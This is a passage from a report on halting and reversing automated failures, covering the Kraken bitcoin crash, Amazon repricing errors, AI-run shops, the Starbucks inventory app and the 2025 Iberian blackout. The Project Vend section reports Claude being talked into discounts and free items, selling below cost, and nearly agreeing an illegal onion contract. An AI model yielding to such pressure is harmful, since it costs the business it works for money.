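According to CoinLab, Kraken's support account posted on 21 November that the platform had processed every order correctly, that its security teams had found no breach or compromised accounts, and that the trades would stand. Kraken hasn't confirmed what caused the selling.

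Kraken took the same position after ether crashed on its platform in February 2021. A spokesperson said that it generally reverses trades only "where there has been an error in order matching", according to The Block's *What caused the ETH flash crash on Kraken?* (2021). Kraken paid some customers then, but insisted on calling the payments "retention incentives", not refunds. The same Canadian-dollar book had failed before, in 2019, when bitcoin traded there at C$118, according to Cryptonary's *BTC flash crash sees price hit $87 on Kraken* (2019).

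So Kraken's test for error is whether the software matched the orders properly. A sale at 71% below the market passes if the best bid really was that low. US exchanges in 2010, by contrast, cancelled trades based on price, whether or not any machine had failed.

Other crypto firms have different rules. Gemini, another exchange, reserves the right to reverse orders after a malfunction or a severe disruption if that is necessary for a fair and orderly market. Paradigm, a network through which traders deal directly with each other, can't cancel trades because it isn't a party to them, but it may ask the other side to agree to a reversal.

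Kraken's policy is defensible. The exchange had already told everyone in its rules that trades were final, and taking the bitcoin back would have punished the only people bidding when buyers were badly needed.

The twelve hours before the low are harder to defend, because the fall was too slow to be a flash event and Kraken had the power to act. Kraken's *Exchange Trading Rules* let it suspend trading in disorderly conditions or after excessive price moves. They also describe milder measures, such as accepting only orders with a price limit, although Kraken reserves these for times when the platform is struggling. The rules also state that the exchange uses no automatic circuit breakers, so someone had to notice the problem and decide to step in, and the low came at 3:00 on a Saturday morning in Toronto.

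Kraken automatically rejects market orders when the gap between the best bid and the best offer exceeds a limit, typically 2.5% to 20% of the price, depending on the pair. But if bids and offers fall together, the gap stays narrow and orders pass the check.

US-style price bands might also have missed most of the slide, because they follow the price down. A price that falls steadily by 10% an hour for twelve hours loses about 72% but stays close to the five-minute average that sets the bands. Kraken's price fell less evenly, and the final drop from C$33,750 to C$24,250 might well have triggered a pause, but by then bitcoin was already about 60% too cheap. Kraken's own US-dollar price, converted at the public exchange rate, would have been a better reference. A 10% limit around that figure would have stopped trading at least an hour before the low, and probably much earlier.

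### Why blockchain payments are final

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update together. To send bitcoin, the owner signs a message with a secret key, and the network's computers check the signature and the balance. About every ten minutes, one of them adds a block of new payments, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old payment changes its block's fingerprint, so an attacker would have to rebuild that block and every later one faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

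A US share trade is only a promise until it settles the next day, but on a blockchain the ledger entry is itself the transfer. People who receive large sums in bitcoin often wait about an hour, until several more blocks have made it impractical to rewrite the ledger. That wait protects them from fraud, but it gives no official a chance to cancel a mistake. Ordinarily, the sender can get the coins back only if the recipient signs a new payment.

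One famous exception came in 2016, when most users of the Ethereum blockchain responded to a large theft by adopting new software that moved the stolen coins back. Some refused, and the two versions of the ledger have run separately ever since, so this remedy is too drastic for a bad trade.

Trades on Kraken usually don't use a blockchain. Kraken holds its customers' coins and records each trade by changing balances in its own books. In principle, it could reverse a trade until the buyer withdraws the coins. But its rules let customers withdraw at once, within limits, and define settlement as the point after which "no further adjustments or claims can be made by either party".

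Kraken could create a delay. Its *Terms of Service for Canadian clients* (2026) allow it to reject or limit withdrawals at any time without notice, and to correct or cancel transactions after an "error", which they don't define. When customers pay by credit card or money transfer, Kraken can also require them to keep enough in their accounts for 120 days to cover the payment, presumably because such payments can bounce and bitcoin can't be recalled. Holding coins bought at absurd prices for a few hours would be a much smaller step. As in any market, it would still leave the problem of buyers who had already resold.

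### A halt inside the token

In decentralised finance, or DeFi, no exchange holds the coins or can suspend trading. People trade through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that usually nobody can alter once they are running. In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, a paper for a 2026 Financial Cryptography workshop talk, Vander Vos proposes putting the halt in the token instead. He works for Circle, which issues a large dollar-linked token.

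Most tokens are smart contracts that record who owns how much. Vander Vos adds one number to the contract, a time before which it rejects all transfers. To start a halt, the contract sets that time to five minutes from now. Since every trading program has to call the same contract to move the token, they all stop together.

The contract also needs to know when to start a halt. Blockchain programs can't see outside prices, so they rely on services called oracles to supply them. Vander Vos compares several designs:

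| When the price is checked | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before every transfer | Misses no price move | Slow, and every transfer pays for a check |
| Continuously, by an outside service | Cheaper, and can use complex analysis | Depends on a service that could fail or be manipulated |
| At intervals of time or trading volume | Spreads the cost | Blind between checks |

Checking before every transfer is also difficult because Ethereum undoes everything a transaction changed when a program rejects it. A contract that set a pause and then rejected the transfer that triggered it would therefore undo the pause. To keep the pause in place, the contract would have to let the transaction finish without moving any tokens, and other programs might mistake that for a successful payment.

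Many tokens exist on several blockchains at once. Vander Vos proposes that the contract on one chain send a halt message to the others. Those messages take time, and until they arrive, sellers could move to a chain that was still open.

He would have the token's holders vote on the thresholds and pay for the monitoring, which he thinks is fair because they benefit. But holders also have an interest in stopping other people from selling, and the design is meant to halt only price falls.

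Vander Vos gives sample code for the design but reports no test of it, on a live token or in a simulation. His claim that nobody could bypass the halt is too strong, because exchanges like Binance and Kraken record trades in their own books without moving tokens on a blockchain, and those trades would continue. The design would not work for bitcoin itself, which has no token contract to put it in. A five-minute freeze on all transfers would also stop ordinary payments and prevent borrowers from adding tokens to a deposit before a program liquidates it.

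Where it did work, the design would give a token a common halt for the first time. It would not reverse trades made before the pause, so if the trigger were slow, the worst trades would stand.

### The missing conditions

| Condition | Sterling, 2016 | Crypto, October 2025 | Kraken, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can halt every venue | No | No | Yes, for the affected books |
| Common measure of error | Price, but no agreed low | Price, but exchanges differed | Yes |
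| Data public at once | Only in part | Yes, exchange by exchange | Yes |
| Agreed test for a bad trade | No | No | Only for matching faults |
| Delay before settlement | Two business days | None | None, unless Kraken blocked withdrawals |

When sterling crashed in 2016, there was time to void trades, but nobody had the authority to do it for the whole market. In bitcoin's October 2025 crash there was neither the time nor the authority, and compensation from the exchange was about the only remedy left. Kraken had the authority and a price that anyone could check, but no rule that treated a price 71% too low as an error. Because its trades settle at once, such a rule would have had to block them before they happened.

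## Automated pricing in online retail and logistics

Amazon controls its marketplace much as Kraken controls its order books. It runs the site and can take down any listing, and anyone can look up the prices. Many sellers are independent businesses that use programs to change their prices when rivals change theirs. These programs can fail in much the same ways as trading programs, but once goods have shipped, a sale is harder to reverse than a trade recorded in a ledger.

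### A $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes tracking the prices of the new copies each day until he worked out the rules that set them.

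Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

If profnath starts at $100, bordeebook sets its price at $127.06. The next day profnath raises its price to $126.84 and bordeebook to $161.16, so prices double about every three days. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy listed at $3,536,675.57, and eight rounds later, on 18 April, its price peaked at $23,698,655.93.

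Each rule made some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy from a rival if an order came in, so it needed a price well above the rival's. The prices grew exponentially only because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one. If bordeebook had used a multiplier of 1.001, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted slowly down.

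On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed the prices. A climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 rounds, so the loop had been running for about seven weeks if it started near that price and repeated once a day.

The inflated prices were recognizable as errors because the same page listed used copies at $35.54, but no person or program compared the two. US-style price bands would have been hard to apply because they follow recent trades, and an out-of-print textbook may not sell for weeks. A crude cap at ten times the price of the cheapest used copy would have stopped bordeebook's increases within about five days. Eisen mentions no sales at the inflated prices, so there were probably none to reverse.

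### Thousands of items for a penny

A price that is far too low does much more damage than one that is far too high, because customers buy at that price. RepricerExpress, a Derry company, sold software that kept sellers' Amazon prices just below their competitors'. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, the software cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p, according to The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*.

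Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of the problem when a competitor rang to tell him that all his listings were priced at a penny. He took his shop offline at once, but he had received 1,600 orders within the hour. Another seller, Judith Blackford, phoned Amazon and found the support line closed until morning.

RepricerExpress had a fix in place by 8 p.m., according to ChannelX, a trade news site. The company was still restoring the old prices at 11:08 that night and had largely finished early on Saturday, according to its emails to clients, quoted in Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The rollback was simple because the company had kept the prices that sellers originally gave it, but it did not undo the orders customers had already placed.

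The pricing errors were obvious. Even a board game that sold for 99p instead of £12.99 was 92% below its correct price, far beyond the 60% threshold that US exchanges set in 2010. Amazon said it immediately cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders and charged sellers nothing for them. It never published a total, so the number that got through is unclear.

### Why dispatch is the deadline

The orders Amazon could not cancel were the ones its warehouses had already sent out. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025), a customer's order is only an offer to buy. The contract begins when Amazon dispatches the goods, and each parcel makes a separate contract. If Amazon finds before then that it listed an item too cheaply, it can cancel the order. (These terms cover Amazon's own sales. When an independent business sells through the site, the contract is between that business and the buyer.)

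The rule helped Amazon with an earlier mistake over iPAQ handheld computers. Customers had received an automatic acknowledgement but no dispatch email, so under Amazon's terms there was no contract yet. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, cautioned that the terms apply only if they are properly part of the agreement, and customers could place orders without seeing them.

The time between order and dispatch therefore allows errors to be corrected, as does the time between a share trade and its settlement. Dispatch usually comes sooner, though, and at a different moment for each parcel, whereas a day's share trades all settle together. Orders with faster delivery left less time to correct the price in 2014. One seller managed to cancel those that weren't marked for urgent shipping, according to Fortune (2014), but Amazon said it could do nothing about orders it had dispatched.

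Losses also depended on who shipped the goods. The video games retailer Go2Games estimated that the fault affected £358,000 of its stock. It stopped orders from its own warehouse but could not stop about £11,000 of goods (about 3% of the affected stock) that Amazon was shipping for it, as City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* reports. Le Corre thought he had sold £50,000 to £100,000 of stock, and Amazon had marked more than £30,000 of it as dispatched before he could cancel, so he may have lost more than half.

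Amazon's warehouses did not always stop an order, even when there was time to do so. One customer ordered 59 mobile phones at 1p each from Stephen Palmer, who sold televisions and phones. Palmer called to stop the order, but Amazon's distribution centre marked it as dispatched 24 hours later. He told The Guardian that "it's very hard to put a human being into the process". Amazon could change a listing or an order on its website within minutes, but this did not help if the warehouse kept packing.

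Once goods had been dispatched, sellers depended on customers' goodwill to get them back. Amazon's terms, in line with consumer law, give a buyer 14 days after delivery to change their mind but give the seller no such right. Go2Games appealed to buyers on Facebook. Some said they felt like vultures and offered to return the goods, while others demanded delivery.

The sellers bore most of the loss. Go2Games had shipped £10,990.78 of goods for which customers paid £146.59. Blackford, who ran a fancy dress business from her back bedroom, put her loss at £15,000 to £20,000 and feared bankruptcy. Amazon told sellers to ask the software company about compensation, but it was unclear at the time how much, if anything, the company would pay.

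The cancellations also hurt sellers. Amazon's rating system counted a cancelled order against the seller, whatever the reason, whereas an exchange doesn't mark down the broker when it voids a trade. One cosmetics seller's account went from "excellent" to "poor" within hours. Amazon may have corrected the ratings later, since RepricerExpress said that Amazon had promised not to penalise anyone.

Amazon could have kept most of this reversible by holding any order priced at, say, less than a quarter of the item's usual price until the seller confirmed it, though genuine clearance sales would then ship a few hours late. Amazon's current terms include milder checks on its own goods. It reviews the price before taking payment, and it limits orders to the quantities an ordinary household would buy, which would have caught the 59 phones.

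### AI systems running shops and stock

The programs behind the book loop followed fixed formulas. Retailers now use AI for much more of this work, including their supply chains, according to *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, 'smart' shopping* (Gross, 2026), which draws on their earnings calls. Yet there appears to be no public record of a large, fast failure of an AI system that routes goods or runs warehouses. The documented failures are smaller or slower, or people dispute AI's role in them.

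In 2025 Anthropic had a version of its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Staff talked it into giving discounts and free items. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claude sold without checking what they cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claude bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

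The people running the experiment could stop the shop at any time, because Claude depended on staff from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, to restock the shelves. Pricing errors were also easy to define, because a shop that sells below cost loses money. But Claude did not reliably have the cost available when it quoted a price. An exchange already has a reference price, while a shop has to record what it paid and put that figure where the seller will use it. Anthropic does not report recovering any of the money lost on these sales.

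Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The AI shopkeeper could always see what each item had cost, had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could not buy anything without a human check. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The newer models probably account for some of the improvement, and by then the staff had also grown tired of haggling.

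Adding an AI manager helped less. It used the same underlying model as the AI shopkeeper and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A second program with the same weaknesses is poorly suited to stopping the first. Human intervention worked better when the two AIs were about to agree a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought months later. An employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the AIs dropped the plan. Cancelling cost nothing because nobody had signed anything or shipped any onions.

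Results since then have been mixed. An AI-run café in Stockholm did good business in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Both businesses operate from a single location that an owner can close.

Starbucks used AI on a much larger scale. In September 2025 it gave its North American coffee shops an app that counted milk, syrups and other ingredients with tablet cameras and laser sensors. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items. The counts determined what the company sent each shop, so if the app counted too many cartons of milk, the shop received too few.

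A barista could see the mistake by looking at the shelf, but head office, which had the power to stop it, saw only the app's figure, which was wrong for the same reason as the order. Press reports of miscounts appeared in February 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, Starbucks told NomadGo, the app's maker, on 3 April that it was scrapping the tool, which was by then in 11,300 shops. Within days NomadGo cut the technical team that ran the account. Starbucks did not tell its baristas for another six weeks, so they apparently kept counting stock with the app after that team was gone.

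Starbucks then went back to counting by hand. The rollback worked, but it couldn't recover the drink sales that shops had already lost. Starbucks also shared comments from baristas who thought the app had improved their work, so the app probably failed less badly in some shops.

The largest losses came at Amazon in March 2026, but the role of AI is in dispute. On 2 March a fault showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout and reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Another fault that week shut shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before staff met to discuss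 it.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has an obvious interest in this account, but the deleted phrase doesn't contradict it, since "AI-assisted" could cover an engineer taking a tool's advice. In both accounts, the AI's output reached the website only through a person.

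Amazon could detect these faults from its own counts of errors and orders, and it could stop them. It could not reverse the damage, because orders that customers never placed left no transactions to cancel. Amazon responded by adding what it called "controlled friction" to changes in its most important systems, with stricter reviews and more documentation. This friction is a form of slack in Perrow's sense, and Amazon had to create it deliberately.

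The lack of any reported large logistics failure is weak evidence that none has happened. Misrouted pallets don't go into a public record as share trades do, and companies may not know about their own errors. For decades warehouses counted their stock only twice a year, so errors could stay hidden for months, according to PYMNTS's *Physical AI Rewrites the Economics of the Backorder* (2026).

### Delay, stock and distance

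Prices show when a shop is selling too cheaply. They are much less useful for detecting that a program is sending goods to the wrong place or ordering too much at a fair price, which is close to what Knight Capital's router did with shares. A logistics company has other measures, but the normal range differs for each one.

| Measure | When an error shows | Why a bad figure may be fine |
|---|---|---|
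| Delay | After the promised time has passed | The promise may have been wrong |
| Stock level | When someone counts correctly | A full shelf before Christmas is good planning |
| Distance | As soon as the route is set | The short road may be closed |

The measures also conflict. A Pizza Hut franchisee sued the chain in May 2026 over its AI delivery system, claiming that it gave drivers enough information to pick the orders with the biggest tips and carry several at once, which made deliveries late. As far as the public record shows, the court has not yet tested that claim, but carrying several orders on one trip does cut the distance per order and make some customers wait longer.

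A company can combine the measures by giving each a cost. Suppose a program has two plans for a lorry. Plan A covers 120 miles, arrives on time and leaves the shops 40 cases short. Plan B covers 180 miles, delivers every case and arrives three hours late. The company might reckon

cost = $2 per mile + $5 per missing case + $20 per hour late

Plan A then costs $440 and plan B costs $420, so B is better. If the shops serve commuters and each late hour costs $100, B costs $660 and A is better by a wide margin. Neither hourly cost is wrong, and a customer, a driver and a shop manager could each defend a different one. Traders seldom have this problem, because the price of a share is what one of them paid the other, so both already accept it as the measure of the deal.

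Companies use cost formulas like this to plan routes, and the results may be good enough for a single firm that bears all the costs. Problems arise when one firm's fault affects another. If a retailer's program sends a supplier's lorries to the wrong depot, the two firms have to agree what an hour's delay was worth before they can work out how much is owed.

The difficulty of comparing different kinds of harm is less of an obstacle to halting than to reversing. A company can pause an ordering program when any one measure goes far outside its usual range, for example when an order is ten times the size of last month's, without deciding how a late lorry compares with an empty shelf. It needs to make that comparison to decide who should be restored to their earlier position and who should pay for it. Some losses, such as spoiled milk, can't be reversed.

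## The Iberian power cut of April 2025

Every power station connected to an electricity grid can read the same measure of error, the grid's frequency, at the same moment, whereas a logistics company has several measures that can disagree. The grid also has an operator with legal authority over the whole network, and automatic switches that disconnect equipment when a reading crosses a set limit, much as price bands block trades. Spain and Portugal had all of this on 28 April 2025, yet at 12:33 both countries lost their entire mainland supply within half a minute of the first large disconnection.

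### Frequency and voltage

The large generators that feed Europe's grid turn in step, producing current that alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). The grid stores almost no electricity, so supply has to match use at every moment. When use exceeds supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A shortage in one country therefore lowers the frequency across the continent within seconds. Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, note that the frequency moved by about 0.1 Hz in Riga, more than 2,500 kilometres away, shortly before Spain's lines to France disconnected.

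Outsiders can also read the grid's frequency. Slides by EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, use an independent monitoring network's recordings to show a step of about 0.05 Hz at 12:30, three minutes before the blackout. EPRI suggests three possible causes: the market's trading intervals, plants cutting output on instruction, or plants disconnecting. As with a share price, everyone can see that something has happened, but not why.

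Because everyone on the grid reads the same frequency, emergency rules can depend on it. In Spain, relays (automatic switches that respond to a measurement) disconnect the pumps at hydroelectric stations when the frequency falls to 49.5 Hz, and more pumps at 49.3 Hz. At 49 Hz they start to cut off factories and local networks. This load shedding lets other customers keep their power. The thresholds come from *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), an account by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica.

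Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current, and it varies from place to place. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage changes mostly because of reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing any work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line carrying little current produces more than it absorbs, so voltages tend to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so it has to be balanced locally. On 28 April the abnormal voltages stayed largely inside Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance spread across Europe.

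Red Eléctrica can switch lines in and out, cut exports and order power stations to run when it needs them for stability. It had no equipment of its own that could adjust voltage continuously, so it relied on other companies' stations for that.

### Half an hour of remedies

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. Experts from two operators unaffected by the blackout chaired it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). The panel published its factual findings in October 2025 and its conclusions in March 2026. Red Eléctrica, whose report came out first, had an obvious reason to stress other companies' faults, but the two accounts mostly agree on the sequence of events.

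At 12:03 the power flowing between Spain and France began to swing, and some voltages swung with it by up to 30 kV. Red Eléctrica traced this to a solar plant in Badajoz province whose controls had probably malfunctioned. A second swing, across the whole European grid, began at 12:19. Following their agreed protocol, the operators connected extra lines, cut exports to France and Portugal, and fixed the flow on a direct-current link at 1,000 megawatts (MW) towards France. The swings were pulling voltages down, so the operators also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power.

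The swings stopped, but all of these measures tended to raise the voltage, which climbed from 12:22. Staff began reconnecting the reactors by hand. By 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, and there was no time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica also called for a gas-fired station in Andalusia to help hold the voltage steady, but the station needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00. Another unit in the region had dropped out the evening before, and after checking that morning Red Eléctrica had decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's factual report.

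Wind and solar plants added to the rise because most of them absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was:

reactive power absorbed = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for every unit of output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports, based on the panel's findings, that large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 MW between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48. That removed about 100 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power absorption when it was most needed. Gas, nuclear and large hydroelectric stations were supposed to correct the voltage, but some absorbed less than their target. The rules required them to meet it only 75% of the time, and they faced no penalty for missing it.

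### Twenty-seven seconds

Most of the times below come from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarizes the factual report. Most of the amounts come from ENTSO-E's slides.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada disconnects, losing 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
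| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 | Lines to Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France stops and the grid collapses |

Just before the first disconnection, the voltage on the main grid at Granada was 417.9 kV, well inside Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. The relay that acted was measuring the plants' own 220 kV network, on the other side of the transformer. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so a normal voltage on the main grid produced an excessive one on the plants' side. If so, the main-grid voltage would not have shown the operator the problem that the relay detected.

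The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 Mvar, more than the 500 MW reduction had removed. After they disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there rose to about 424 kV. Nineteen seconds then passed without another large disconnection. In the passages that Albustami and Taha cite, the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds and that only automatic equipment could have limited the rise.

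The third group of disconnections shows how useful a common measure can be. Red Eléctrica could identify 834 MW of lost generation from individual plants' records, but anyone with the frequency record could estimate from the speed of the fall that the total was about 1,150 MW. Finding out which plants made up the difference took months, and the panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies.

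By 12:33:18 Spain had lost over 2,500 MW, about a tenth of what the country was using. More power flowed in from France to fill the gap, reaching 3,807 MW before the two systems fell out of step. No plant in Portugal had disconnected up to that point.

### How protection spread the failure

High voltage can destroy equipment, so it makes sense for a plant's owner to install a relay that disconnects the plant when the voltage gets too high. But when a plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises for its neighbours, and their relays may disconnect them too. Each disconnection also reduces the power flowing through the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up further. Like the stop-loss orders of 2010, each relay was a sensible precaution that helped to trigger the next, an example of the tight coupling Perrow described.

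Common limits might have stopped this, and Spain had them on paper. Plants on the 400 kV network had to stay connected at 440 kV for at least an hour and survive brief rises to 480 kV. But the grid itself could run at up to 435 kV, just over 1% below the point where owners could reasonably start to protect their plants. Portugal's operating limit was 420 kV. Many owners had set their relays to act too early, too fast or on readings from the wrong place. The final report found at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. US share venues all apply the same price bands, but each Spanish plant used settings chosen by its owner.

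Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Relays on the transmission network acted at the right frequencies, disconnecting first the pumps and then large industrial customers. That would have been the right response to a plain shortage of power. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage, and Red Eléctrica believes that this spread the voltage problem to the northern half of Spain, where more plants then disconnected. The safeguard responded to frequency, but the fault was in voltage. Kraken's check on the gap between bids and offers also measured something other than the fault.

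One of the operators' earlier remedies also made the situation worse. They had fixed the direct-current link at 1,000 MW towards France, and it kept exporting that amount until the last moment, while Spain was cutting off its own customers.

ENTSO-E calls the power cut the first overvoltage blackout in Europe's history, yet Spain had no voltage violation under the official scale for classifying grid incidents. The legal blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces the relevant part of the final report. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

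Large electricity customers can disturb a grid in the same way as generators. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made many data centres, which run AI models and other online services, switch to their own backup supplies at almost the same time, without instruction from the grid operator. The sudden loss of demand pushed up frequency and voltage. The grid survived, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated. Each data centre had acted on its own protective settings, as the Spanish plants did, and the operator had to deal with the combined effect.

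### Whether more time would have helped

A power station's heavy spinning parts resist changes in speed. Wind and solar plants don't provide this resistance, called inertia, unless their owners add special controls or batteries. Wang and colleagues argue that inertia gets too little attention in the official reports. The disturbance reached the French border, over 700 kilometres away, in less than four seconds. In their simulation, four times as much inertia in Spain and Portugal would have cut its speed to 36% of what it was.

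By that figure, the trip to the border would have taken up to about 11 seconds. That would have helped automatic equipment, but not staff who needed minutes to connect a reactor. The simulation also starts with the loss of 1,916 MW in south-western Spain, so it can't show that inertia would have prevented the voltage-driven disconnections. Red Eléctrica says that more inertia would only have slowed the fall in frequency slightly. It is defending its own planning, but academics at the UK Energy Research Centre agree in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) that a lack of inertia did not cause the collapse.

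Wang and colleagues are more persuasive about the general trend. In the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, overloaded lines took tens of seconds to minutes to overheat and disconnect, so operators had some chance to step in. In grids with a lot of wind and solar power, failures can spread within seconds, which Wang and colleagues compare to avalanches rather than falling dominoes. They favor adding both inertia and new lines to France. In the simulation, spending $1.7 billion on inertia alone reduced the frequency disturbance by 9%, while spending the same sum on both reduced it by 23%.

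### Halting a grid

The lines to France disconnected automatically when the two systems fell out of step. This was the part of the day most like a successful trading halt. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear reactor disconnected, but the rest of the European grid kept running normally.

The Spanish and Portuguese grids had no equivalent of CME's five-second pause. Investors keep their holdings when an exchange stops trading, but stopping a grid causes the blackout that everyone is trying to avoid. The practical alternative is to cut off part of the network and save the rest. Red Eléctrica says this was impossible because the Spanish grid is so interconnected. Nobody could know in advance which plants an overvoltage would disconnect, or therefore whether supply and demand would balance in the remaining part.

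### Starting again

Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run their own pumps and controls, so they can't restart by themselves after a blackout. Operators can bring in power from a neighbouring country or use the few stations capable of a black start, which means starting without outside power. Such a station feeds a small area, and operators reconnect customers as they add generators, to keep supply and demand in balance. They then match the area's frequency to a neighbouring area's and join the two.

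Spain restarted its grid mainly with power from its neighbours, and Portugal used two black-start stations. According to the engineering magazine PAC World, the link from Morocco was live again at 13:04 and one from France at 13:35, and Portugal had its two areas running at 16:11 and 17:26. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, reports that only 55% of Spain's supply was back at 22:55. Portugal's transmission grid was complete at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00, but Spanish demand did not fully recover until 11:00.

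Restoring power was more like reopening a market than cancelling trades. Restarting the plants gave people electricity from that moment on, but did nothing about the hours without it. A share trade settles after a delay, whereas people use electricity the instant a generator produces it, so Red Eléctrica could not undo the effects of a relay tripping at 12:33:16.

### Deaths and other losses

The authorities confirmed eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026). Wang and colleagues attribute at least eight deaths to disrupted medical care, but that can't be right for all of them, because four of the eight confirmed deaths had causes such as carbon monoxide from generators and fires from candles.

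The full death toll may be much higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou used death records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died in late April 2025 without a blackout, allowing for temperature, season and the pandemic. Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for 98 of these extra deaths. There was no clear increase in Portugal.

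*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and estimated 147 excess deaths, a similar figure, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Of 161 other spring days from six years, eleven had a larger three-day excess, so increases of this size also happen in Spain without a blackout. It still seems more likely than not that the blackout killed more than seven people there, because two different models show a rise on the same two days and frail people depend on powered equipment and home visits. But 167 is a rough estimate, and the excess largely disappears over the full week, perhaps because some of those who died were already very ill.

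Wang and colleagues put the economic loss at about €1.6 billion and count more than 780 cancelled flights. Governments and companies can pay compensation for some of this, as Binance did for its customers, but they first have to agree on who owes it.

Assigning blame for the blackout has been slow. The Energy Institute reported that Aelec, the utilities' trade association, blamed Red Eléctrica for providing too little voltage control. Red Eléctrica blamed power stations for not absorbing as much reactive power as they should have. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause and said that deciding liability was up to the national authorities. Spain's competition regulator opened more than 30 sanction proceedings against Red Eléctrica and ten other energy companies, but Brussels Signal (2026) reports that none had led to a final ruling a year after the blackout. In the 2010 flash crash, each share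 trade could be judged by its own price, but grid frequency was the same for every plant in Spain, so it could not show whose relay had been wrong.

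## Withdrawing a faulty update: CrowdStrike in 2024 and ChatGPT in 2025

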